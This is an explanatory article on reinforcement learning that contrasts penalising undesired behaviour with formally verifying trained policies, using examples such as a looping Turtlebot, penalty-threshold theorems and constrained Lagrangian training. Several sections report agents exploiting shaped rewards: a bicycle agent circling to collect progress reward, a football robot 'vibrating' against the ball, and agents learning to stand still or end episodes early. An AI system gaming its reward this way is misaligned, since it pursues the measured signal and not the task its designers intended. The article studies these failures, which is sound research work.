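# Reward shaping versus verification: whether penalising undesired behaviour in reinforcement learning can establish that an agent behaves safely

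## What a penalty is and what verification is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. To discourage a behaviour, a designer can give the agent a negative reward, called a penalty, when it behaves that way. Formal verification is done after training. It either proves that the agent follows a stated rule in every case that a stated model covers, or produces a case in which the agent breaks the rule.

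A designer might train a small wheeled robot to drive across a cluttered room to a target. The robot usually arrives, but sometimes it gets stuck in a loop, turning left and right repeatedly until somebody picks it up. The designer subtracts some reward for each reversal and trains the robot again, and the reversals almost disappear from the training record. That evidence is not enough to verify that the robot won't loop.

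*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes a very similar robot, the Turtlebot 3, which is used in research. In simulation, one of the trained controllers makes the robot alternate between right and left turns without end. In an almost identical position, with one extra obstacle 30° to the robot's left, the same controller drives it to the target. Whether the robot loops can depend on details that a designer would probably not think to list.

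### The robot's training

The Turtlebot's state at each time step consists of its position, its heading and the layout of the room around it. It observes only part of this state, through nine numbers: seven distance readings from laser sensors spaced 30° apart, and the angle and distance to the target. Its three possible actions are to move forward, turn left or turn right. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The Turtlebot's policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units each. It is deterministic, so the same nine numbers always produce the same action.

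After each action the robot receives a reward. Amir and colleagues used

$$r_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the target at step $t$, and added 1 when the robot reached the target or subtracted 1 when it hit something. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones weighted down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the notation of *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a run $\tau$ has the return $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

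Training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs a policy might produce, weighted by their probability. A simulator generates the starting positions and room layouts for these runs, and the mix it generates is the training distribution. An optimal policy has the highest expected return possible under the given rewards. The learned policy is the one that training produces, and its expected return may be much lower.

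What the designer wants is a robot at its target and no crash. The term $3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$ rewards something else, progress at each step, because a robot that gets no feedback until it arrives has little to learn from. Adding terms of this sort is reward shaping. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the two apart by writing $\overline{R}$ for the true reward and $\widehat{R}$ for the designed one. (One special form, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies as they were. A penalty on an undesired event does not in general have that form.)

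The constant 0.001 already penalises looping. A robot turning on the spot gets no closer to the target, so it loses 0.001 at every step. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the discounted penalties for an endless loop add up to $0.001/(1-0.99) = 0.1$, a tenth of the penalty for an immediate collision. Training with this penalty still produced the looping controllers.

The designer's extra penalty needs a detector, a rule that decides when to apply it. Suppose the detector sets $c_t = 1$ whenever the robot reverses a turn without having moved forward in between, and $c_t = 0$ otherwise, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. Training then tries to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises

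$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The new penalty appears only in the last term, which is an average and can be offset by the first term. A policy that reverses in some odd corner of some rooms can therefore still score higher than one that never reverses, if it scores well enough elsewhere.

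### Properties, tests and proofs

A property is a precise statement about behaviour that a policy either satisfies or violates. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of runs, where a run is an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state). A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. A counterexample is a run the program can produce that is not in the set. For a rule about a single decision, a counterexample can be just one input on which the network breaks the rule.

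Testing runs a fixed policy on a finite number of cases and records what happens, whereas formal verification covers all the cases at once. Amir and colleagues use a verification query with three parts: the trained network $N$, a precondition $P$ that picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition $Q$ that describes the bad output. The verifier searches for an input $x$ for which $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$ both hold. To check for head-on collisions, $P$ might select the inputs where an obstacle is directly ahead, a side is clear and the target is still some distance away, and $Q$ might be "the network outputs forward". If the verifier finds such an $x$, it reports SAT (for "satisfiable") and returns the input. If it proves that none exists, it reports UNSAT, and the property holds.

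### Safety and liveness

"Never hits an obstacle" and "does not loop for ever" are different kinds of rule, though they look alike. The first is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens, and the second is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. Lamport (1977) used these terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

Safety and liveness properties differ in what it takes to detect a violation. According to Lamport's course notes, *Session 9 Liveness*, a finite part of a run can show that the run violates a safety property, but for a liveness property one has to look at the whole run, which may be infinite. For example, a collision at step 40 is enough to show that a robot has violated a rule against collisions. But if the robot is required to drive off eventually, watching it reverse 10,000 times doesn't show a violation,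 because it may still drive off at the next step.

Alpern and Schneider turned this into definitions. Write $\alpha$ for a finite beginning of a run and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation. Then $L$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in L,$$

so that no beginning, however bad, is beyond rescue. For a safety property $S$, every run outside $S$ has some finite beginning $\alpha$ after which rescue is impossible: $\alpha\beta \notin S$ for all $\beta$. "Does not loop for ever" fits the first definition, since any stretch of turning has a continuation in which the robot moves forward. "Reaches the target, with no collision on the way" mixes the two, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

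A penalty cannot target endless looping directly, because a reward arrives at a particular step, when the detector has only a finite stretch of behaviour to go on. The designer has to penalise a finite sign of looping instead. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), working with the same type of robot in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, used the rule that after a left turn the robot may not turn right until it has moved forward, and the same with left and right swapped. This rule is a safety property, but it is not equivalent to forbidding endless looping. A robot that turns left, corrects itself to the right and drives off breaks the rule without looping, while one that spins to the left for ever obeys it. Corsi and colleagues wrote a separate rule against turns larger than 180°.

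A deadline, like a finite sign of looping, makes failure detectable in finite time. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts the requirement that a drone "must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because after 30 minutes it is clear whether the drone has failed.

A verifier can prove more than an observer can because it has access to the policy itself. Lamport notes that someone who knows which algorithm produced a run may be able to infer that the good thing will never happen. If the Turtlebot turns left and then right, it faces the same way as before, and if nothing in the room has moved, its nine numbers are also the same. A deterministic policy must then repeat the two turns, so two steps are enough to prove an endless loop. Amir and colleagues would have preferred to check that the robot eventually makes progress towards the target, but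 they found this hard to formulate without a map of the room, so they checked the weaker property that it never gets stuck turning in place.

### Three statements about one robot

After retraining with the penalty, the designer might be in a position to make any of the following statements.

| Statement | What it ranges over | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training lowered the expected penalty | An average over runs from the training distribution, weighted by probability | Rare violations, and anything outside that distribution |
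| No violation was seen in $n$ trials | The $n$ runs that somebody carried out | Every other run |
| No violation exists in any case the model covers | Every case in the model, however improbable | Cases outside the model, and properties that nobody wrote down |

The first two statements can be true when the third is false. In an invented example, a policy never reverses in 999 episodes out of 1,000, but in the remaining one it gets stuck and reverses 400 times. Its average is 0.4 reversals an episode. If the average was 13 before the penalty, the penalty has cut it by 97%, and the first statement is true. A batch of 100 random trials will contain no reversals about nine times in ten, and then the second statement is also true. The third is false if the model includes the situation in which the robot gets stuck.

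Real measurements show the same gaps. Corsi and colleagues trained policies with a cost on reversals, which acted as a penalty whose size the training procedure adjusted as it went along. Reversals fell from about 13 an episode to almost none, and the share of successful runs rose from about 87% to about 95%. They then ran a verifier on 60 policies trained with this and two further rules, and on 60 trained without them. All 60 policies trained without the rules could break the rule against reversals. Of the others, 22 could still break it and 38 provably could not. The cost therefore reduced reversals, but training with it did not show whether a particular policy could still break the rule. In their introduction, Corsi and colleagues go further than these results allow, claiming that verification proved the method yields "safe agents to deploy in *any* environment". They are more accurate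 in their list of limitations, where they write that the method "does not completely guarantee" safe policies.

Testing can miss failures that verification finds. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on Particle World, a simple simulated navigation task, and selected the five best. They recorded no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs that lead to a collision for all five agents. Another table in the paper, listing the same five random seeds, gives collision rates of between 0.21% and 0.62%, so it seems that longer testing could have found some of the failures.

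### An input to training and a judgement on its output

A penalty changes the reward that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network's weights. It is used only during training, so the robot computes no reward or penalty when it later drives around the room. Verification assesses the finished weights without changing them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that penalising unsafe actions is one way to increase safety but does not guarantee it, even once the agent has stopped exploring and acts on the best it has learned.

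Penalties are still useful, and proofs alone are not sufficient. The 38 policies that passed were well behaved because of their training, and verification only confirmed this. Without a verifier, a designer might have had a good robot but no way to tell it from one of the 22 that did not pass.

Proving that an agent is unsafe also doesn't fix it. Corsi and colleagues complain in the 2024 paper that a verifier typically returns only a yes or a no, and that after a no "it is not clear what practitioners should do". Among hundreds of trained models with near-perfect test results, they found none that was safe over the whole range of inputs. Sometimes the verifier doesn't reach a verdict. When Corsi and colleagues checked their 60 specially trained policies in 2022 against the rule on turns larger than 180°, the verifier reached its 36-hour limit on 19 of them.

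Even a yes answer holds only for the model and weights used in the query. The loop checks on the Turtlebot assume that each turn is exactly 30°, which shifts every sensor reading by one place, so they don't cover a robot whose wheels slip on carpet. If a designer responds to a counterexample by raising the penalty and retraining, the network has new weights, and the earlier results, good or bad, prove nothing about it.

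## How large a penalty must be to change the best policy

The theoretical case for penalties is strong. If the penalty for a violation is large enough, then under fairly mild conditions the optimal policy produces no violations. In simple problems, the designer can calculate how large the penalty must be.

Suppose a robot can reach its target either by cutting through a forbidden zone or by going round it. Leave the penalty out for a moment. Let $V_s$ be the highest expected return of any policy that takes the shortcut, and $V_c$ the highest expected return of any policy that complies with the rule. The designer now subtracts $\lambda$ for every violation. A compliant policy never pays, so the best one still earns $V_c$. A policy that breaks the rule pays at least once, so it earns at most $V_s - \lambda$. Every violating policy therefore scores below the best compliant one if

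$$V_s - \lambda < V_c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

If the best violating policy breaks the rule only once, a smaller penalty is not enough, because that policy still comes out ahead. When the shortcut earns 12 and the way round earns 10, the penalty must exceed 2. At exactly 2 the routes tie, and an optimal policy may take either. (A 2026 experiment with language models uses the same threshold.)

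Penalties also do well in practice. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In some configurations a monitor overrode unsafe actions during training, and in another the agent had no monitor and lost reward for each violation. When the agents later acted without a monitor, those trained with only the penalty were consistently among the best.

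### When failure comes after the mistake

The short derivation assumes that the agent is penalised at the moment it breaks the rule, but the decisive mistake often comes earlier. For example, a robot that drives off a shelf has not yet broken any rule while it is falling, but it can no longer avoid doing so.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a finite threshold exists in this setting too. They start from a set of failure states that the system should never enter. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A robot on the shelf is inside the kernel, and a falling robot is outside it.

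Their theorem states that there is a finite penalty $\lambda^*$ above which all optimal policies avoid failure from every state in the kernel and perform the task as well as any policy that avoids failure can. The theorem assumes that the system is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that a system outside the kernel must fail within some maximum time $T_f$, whatever the agent does. A deterministic system with finitely many states always has such a maximum. Many smooth continuous-time models don't, because an agent that starts outside the kernel but close enough to it can put off failure for any length of time.

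The proof compares the value of being outside the kernel with the value of being inside it. Outside, failure arrives within $T_f$ steps, so the penalty costs at least $\lambda\gamma^{T_f}$ after discounting. If $R$ is the largest reward available per step out there, no state outside the kernel can be worth more than

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} - \lambda\,\gamma^{T_f}.$$

The best value outside the kernel falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. Inside the kernel, the agent can follow a policy that never fails and so never incurs the penalty, which keeps the best value above a fixed lower bound however large $\lambda$ is. At some finite $\lambda$, the gap between the two values becomes so large that no single-step reward can make up for leaving the kernel. Raising $\lambda$ further only lowers the value of states that an optimal policy never visits, so in this setting a larger penalty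 does no harm.

Because of the factor $\gamma^{T_f}$, slower failures take a larger penalty to deter. Massiani and colleagues work through the robot on the shelf with a deliberately bad reward, which rewards the robot for falling and penalises it for most of its time on the shelf. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a time horizon of 1 (the continuous-time counterpart of a discount factor), their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 if it takes five.

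Reward shaping can also raise the threshold. In another of their examples, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward is for reaching the right orbit at rest, any penalty above zero is enough. If the designer instead rewards the satellite for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, although the reward is only 1 per step. A reward that discourages high speed and use of the thruster needs a penalty of at least 136. A designer who adds terms like these may not notice that the old penalty has become too small.

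### Policies that keep some randomness

Many training algorithms give the agent a bonus for choosing its actions unpredictably, which helps it explore. Entropy measures this unpredictability, and the temperature, $\alpha$, sets the size of the bonus. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Viability of Future Actions* that this bonus weakens the guarantee.

With the bonus, the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's long-run value. An exponential is never zero, so a fatal action keeps some probability however large the penalty. For any tolerance $\delta > 0$, the 2025 theorem therefore gives a finite penalty threshold above which the optimal policy assigns each action that leaves the viability kernel a probability of at most $\delta$. Designers often deploy only the most likely action in each state, and that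 version of the optimal policy is completely safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold.

If a state has one safe action and one fatal action, and the safe one is worth $\Delta$ more, a policy with temperature $\alpha$ picks the fatal one with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\alpha})$. To reduce this probability to 0.1%, $\Delta$ must be about 6.9 times the temperature, so a higher temperature requires a larger penalty. The 0.1% chance applies to each decision, so an agent that spends 1,000 steps at the edge has a 63% chance of stepping over at least once.

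### A penalty that reveals whether a safe policy exists

A runtime assurance system lets an untested controller fly an aircraft, say, and hands over to a trusted backup when necessary. The policy here decides which of the two controllers is in charge. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, gave an explicit penalty for this problem. Their model is a deterministic system with $n$ states, a fixed starting state and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. In every unsafe state they replace the reward with $-\lambda$, where

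$$\lambda = \frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}.$$

No run can collect more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward. A deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state must start repeating itself within $n$ steps, so if it ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so before step $n$. Even after discounting, the penalty then exceeds all the reward the run could collect, so the return is negative. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return is at least zero. The highest achievable return is therefore non-negative exactly when a safe policy exists. In that case, an optimal policy of this kind is safe, and no safe policy has a higher return.

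Such a general formula gives very large penalties. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is about 273 for a system with 100 states and about 2.3 million for one with 1,000 states. If the system's moves are random, Miller and colleagues also divide by the probability of the least likely path of $n$ steps. When the rarest move has a probability of one half, this can multiply the penalty for the 100-state system by about $10^{30}$. In their experiments, they replaced $n$ with the maximum episode length. For 400-step episodes, a reward of 1 per step and their discount factor of 0.995, the formula gives a penalty of about 1,485.

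### The risky shortcut

Rare events need large penalties for the same reason that delayed ones do, because the agent feels only part of the penalty. A policy $\pi$ scores $V(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi)$, where $V(\pi)$ is what it earns before penalties and $D(\pi)$ is the expected discounted number of penalised events. A policy that never causes the event scores $V_c$ at best, so it beats $\pi$ only if

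$$\lambda > \frac{V(\pi) - V_c}{D(\pi)}.$$

If the shortcut that earns 2 more than the way round now leads to a collision only 1% of the time, the penalty for a collision must exceed $2/0.01 = 200$ to make the way round the better choice. A designer who picks 100 because it looks large beside 2 gets a robot that takes the shortcut. If the collision comes 100 steps after the choice and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the threshold rises to $200/0.99^{100}$, or about 546. If the chance of an immediate collision is one in a million, the threshold is 2 million.

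Now suppose the way round isn't completely safe either, because people sometimes step in front of the robot. The way round leads to a collision on 0.1% of trips, and the shortcut on 1.1%. The difference is still 1 percentage point, so a penalty above 200 still makes the robot go round, but it will hit somebody about once in 1,000 trips. A larger penalty makes those collisions count for more without making them any less likely. It can only change which of the available policies scores best, so it can't eliminate the risk if every available policy carries some.

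In this example the robot has one risk-free option, which is not to move. The table gives the scores, ignoring discounting.

| Policy | Earns before penalties | Chance of a collision | Score at $\lambda=100$ | Score at $\lambda=1{,}000$ | Score at $\lambda=20{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 12 | 1.1% | **10.9** | 1 | −208 |
| Go round | 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | **9** | −10 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | **0** |

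Going round is optimal only for penalties between 200 and 10,000. Above that, the best policy is to do nothing. This is consistent with *Safe Value Functions*. If the robot must run no risk, standing still is correct, and a large penalty makes it the best policy, though the designer probably wanted something else. Where noise makes some risk unavoidable, Massiani and colleagues expect penalising failure to harm performance, and they suggest setting a limit on the risk instead.

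### What very large penalties do to training

An agent can also end up doing nothing because training never finds a better policy, even though one exists. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe how this happens in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Many of the agent's early attempts end in violations. If the penalty is large relative to the reward, the agent may soon settle on an unnecessarily cautious policy and explore less. It then gets little of the experience it needs to learn to do the task safely.

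Hamilton and colleagues point out that if most rewards are negative, an agent might also learn to end the episode as fast as it can, since further steps would lower its total reward. In their pendulum task, the episode ended if the pendulum fell too far, so they added 5 to the reward at every step so that the agent would gain reward by keeping it upright.

A very large penalty can also make learning harder, because a neural network that has to estimate values of around 10 in most states and minus several thousand in a few others may learn both badly. Massiani and colleagues warn about this in both papers, and in the 2021 paper they recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though any larger one would work in theory. In the 2025 paper, a one-legged hopping robot lost 500 for entering an unhealthy state. At high temperatures, training sometimes produced a robot that hopped forward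 and sometimes one that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy. The result seems to have depended on the temperature, rather than on the penalty alone.

### Limits on the average cost

Since the right penalty is hard to guess, a designer can state a limit and let the training procedure find the weight. The formal model for this is a constrained Markov decision process. It has a reward and a separate cost, and the task is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit $d$:

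$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Lagrangian methods turn this back into a penalty problem with an adjustable $\lambda$. The agent trains for a while with the current penalty, the procedure estimates the average cost $\hat{J}_c$, and then it updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta(\hat{J}_c - d),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big).$$

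Here $\eta$ is a step size, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and a cap. With $\eta=0.01$ and a limit of 25, an average cost of 40 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15, and an average of 20 lowers it by 0.05.

If no policy can meet the limit, the penalty weight keeps rising. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a heat pump with a limit of zero on discomfort. The controllers could not always meet this limit, because a run could start with the house too warm and the system had no cooling, so the weight rose to its cap of 100. The constrained controllers behaved much like controllers with a large fixed penalty, using more energy and leaving less discomfort. At the upper end of the fixed weights tested, the energy needed to avoid one more unit of discomfort had grown about a hundredfold.

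When the limit on risk is above zero, there may be no fixed penalty that makes the best permitted policy the only optimal one. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, one action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns 1 and leads to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the best permitted policy chooses the failing action 10% of the time. But the optimal policy under a fixed penalty always takes the failing action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, including mixtures that exceed the risk limit.

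The most serious weakness for safety is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy has a cost of 5 in 99 out of 100 episodes and 2,000 in the other. Its average is $(99 \times 5 + 2{,}000)/100 = 24.95$, so it meets the limit. The update lowers $\lambda$ slightly, although one episode in 100 is a disaster. Limits on success rates have the same weakness. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) compares its method with Lagrangian training that requires the agent to reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.95, averaged over starting positions. A policy can meet this requirement even if it never reaches the goal from one starting position in twenty.

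### How much violation remains

Measured results are less extreme than a cost of 2,000 but show the same pattern. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports how far above or below the cost limit the final policies of four methods were on three simulated running tasks. Each entry covers 100 runs, ten from each of ten training seeds. PPO-Lag is a standard Lagrangian method, CPO restricts each update of the policy, and the methods ending in ALM are the paper's own variants. A positive number means the cost was over the limit.

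| Method | Ant: mean | Ant: worst | HalfCheetah: mean | HalfCheetah: worst | Hopper: mean | Hopper: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −11.26 | −4.00 | 6.18 | 68.60 | 3.94 | 50.10 |
| PPO-Lag | −4.96 | −2.30 | −7.74 | −3.20 | −6.56 | 7.70 |
| PPO-ALM | 2.40 | 12.70 | −7.06 | −3.80 | −9.92 | −2.90 |
| SPMA-ALM | −2.68 | 7.20 | −0.74 | 1.90 | −6.06 | −2.70 |

Nine of the twelve averages are within the limit. In three of those nine cases the worst run was over it.

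The final policy can also be much worse than an earlier one from the same training run. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian method kept violations on a pendulum task to about 8% at its best checkpoint, but the final models averaged 43%. The spread between seeds was larger than that average. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, many episodes of the final model ended early, a failure "invisible to the expectation-level constraint signal".

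Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *CRAX*. They tested seven methods, including a plain fixed penalty, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, training for 500 million steps. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. Their formal definition requires the expected cost to stay below the limit from every starting state, but in the experiments they counted a final policy as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 episodes, was below 25. The invented policy with the occasional cost of 2,000 would pass that test about six times in ten.

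Violations are far more common while the agent is still learning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates during training of 47% to 90% across four simulated driving tasks with the standard Lagrangian update, and 21% to 50% with the paper's improved update.

A low violation count can also mean that the agent has nearly stopped doing its task. Quint and colleagues used a standard Lagrangian method to train a simulated car to press a series of buttons. In the harder version of the task, the car committed 0.9% as many violations as an unconstrained agent and earned 0.9% as much return.

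### The optimal policy and the trained network

The threshold theorems describe the optimal policy of a problem in which the states, the rewards and the effects of actions are fixed. To calculate a threshold, the designer must know quantities such as the best return a safe policy can achieve and the longest possible delay before failure. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that these are often hard to obtain.

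A penalty above the threshold does not guarantee that training will find the optimal policy. The proof in *Safe Value Functions* requires the value of each state to be exact, so that penalties outside the viability kernel do not change the values inside it. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so a large penalty in some states can distort its value estimates in others. Massiani and colleagues write that their analysis "breaks down in this case", and they leave open whether any finite penalty makes a policy learned this way safe.

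The sign test of Miller and colleagues has the same limitation. It concerns the highest achievable return, so a trained policy may have a negative return because no safe policy exists, or only because training went badly. A non-negative return proves that a deterministic policy is safe from the model's one starting state. But calculating that return exactly requires following the policy until it starts to repeat itself, which already checks whether the policy is safe.

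Miller and colleagues evaluated each network after every round of training and chose the best performer from those that were safe in the evaluation. In most of their scenarios, 512 units in each hidden layer were enough to get a safe policy. In one scenario, with two vehicles moving along curved paths, they needed 1,024 units per layer, although they set the penalty by the same rule.

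## Why shaped rewards create loops and when penalties remove them

A shaped reward can teach an agent to go round in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest, so the behaviour was, as they wrote, "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

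In *Shaping*, a university lecture, Parr (2024) gives a similar example from robot football. If the designer adds a reward for getting the ball, the robot may learn to "vibrate" against it, touching it repeatedly and never trying to score.

### Adding up one cycle

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 3 − 1 = 2, and a step back still gives −1. Stepping forward and then back therefore gives a total of 1 and returns the agent to where it started. After 100 of these cycles, its total reward equals the 100 for reaching the goal, and it can repeat the cycle forever.

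Discounting limits what a loop can earn, but the limit may still be too high. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, work this out for a general bonus of the same kind. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a number that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, and let the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be $\max(0, \Phi(s')-\Phi(s))$. It pays for every rise in $\Phi$ and charges nothing for a fall. Over a closed cycle of $L$ steps the rises and falls must cancel, so the agent collects half of the total movement:

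$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\max\big(0,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\big|\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big|.$$

This is positive for any cycle on which $\Phi$ changes. In their grid world, an agent can shuttle between two neighbouring squares in six actions: a step, two turns, a step back and two more turns. Each cycle gives a reward of up to 0.118. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating it forever is worth up to $0.118/(1-0.99^6)$, or about 2.0. A direct trip to the goal gives slightly less than 1 for the task and about 1 in bonuses, so the agent can get about as much reward from looping as from going to the goal.

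Penalising steps away from the goal removes the incentive to loop. If Klassen's designer also subtracts 3 for every step away from the goal, a step forward earns 2, a step back loses 4, and the cycle loses 2 overall. The shaping terms cancel, leaving only the ordinary penalty for two steps. Without discounting, Parr's general requirement is that the shaping rewards sum to zero around every cycle.

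The Turtlebot's progress reward, $3\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)$, already penalises a retreat as much as it rewards an equal advance, and it is zero when the robot turns on the spot. The robot's loops must therefore have had a different cause from the bicycle's.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that this remedy takes when later rewards count for less. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state a number, and adds

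$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Their theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, whichever potential function the designer chose.

To see why, add up the shaping terms over a run of $T$ steps, discounting each one:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

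Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the run goes on, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

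A single step in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem rules out only a gain over the whole run.

Tasks that end need a further condition, usually that the potential is zero at every terminal state, meaning every state in which an episode ends. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and it can depend on how the episode ended. Suppose a designer gives the goal a potential of 0 and a crash a potential of −5. Every run that crashes at step $T$ then loses $5\gamma^T$. This has the same effect as an ordinary crash penalty, and it can change which policy is optimal.

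Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Parr puts it, for any shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, adding such a reward may therefore make a new policy optimal, except when it only rescales the original reward.

The converse does not mean that such a term changes the optimal policy in the designer's own environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised all the changes that are harmless in one fixed environment. A new reward $R'$ keeps the optimal policies of the old one if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

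$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was optimal under the old reward. Here $S'$ is the next state, and $\Psi(s)$ is the best value obtainable from $s$ under the new reward. The inequality lets the designer lower the reward for any action that was never optimal. A penalty for looping therefore does no harm to the optimal policies if none of them ever loops, but the designer has to know that in advance.

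### Why a potential cannot deter a violation

A potential-based term never changes the ranking of policies, so it cannot make an unsafe optimal policy suboptimal. For example, the robot earns 12 by taking the shortcut through a forbidden zone and 10 by going round it. The designer might try to keep the robot out by giving every position in the zone a potential of −50 and every other position a potential of 0.

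With a discount factor of 0.99, entering the zone gives the robot a penalty of $0.99\times 50=49.5$. Leaving on the next step gives it a reward of 50, which is worth 49.5 after one step of discounting and so cancels the penalty. If the robot stays longer, it earns 0.5 for each extra step inside, which exactly offsets the additional discounting of the exit reward. The shortcut is therefore still better by 2.

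A penalty of more than 2 for entering the zone makes the route around it optimal, because the robot never recovers the lost reward. The penalty works by changing the task, so there can be no guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

A potential can still help the agent to learn. In Parr's example, an agent balances a pole on a cart and is penalised only when the pole falls. At first, the agent sees no difference between an upright pole and one about to topple. A potential equal to minus the angle from upright gives the agent an early sign that leaning is bad, without changing the best way to balance the pole.

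### What the guarantee leaves open in training

The theorem does not cover how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* that, for a learner that keeps a separate value for each state and action in a table, shaping with $\Phi$ produces the same updates as starting the learner's values at $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ equals the true optimal values, the learner has almost nothing left to learn. Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but adds that the "damage is limited" because the optimal policy has not changed. That is less reassuring for neural networks, because they may never reach the optimal policy and Wiewiora's equivalence does not generally cover them.

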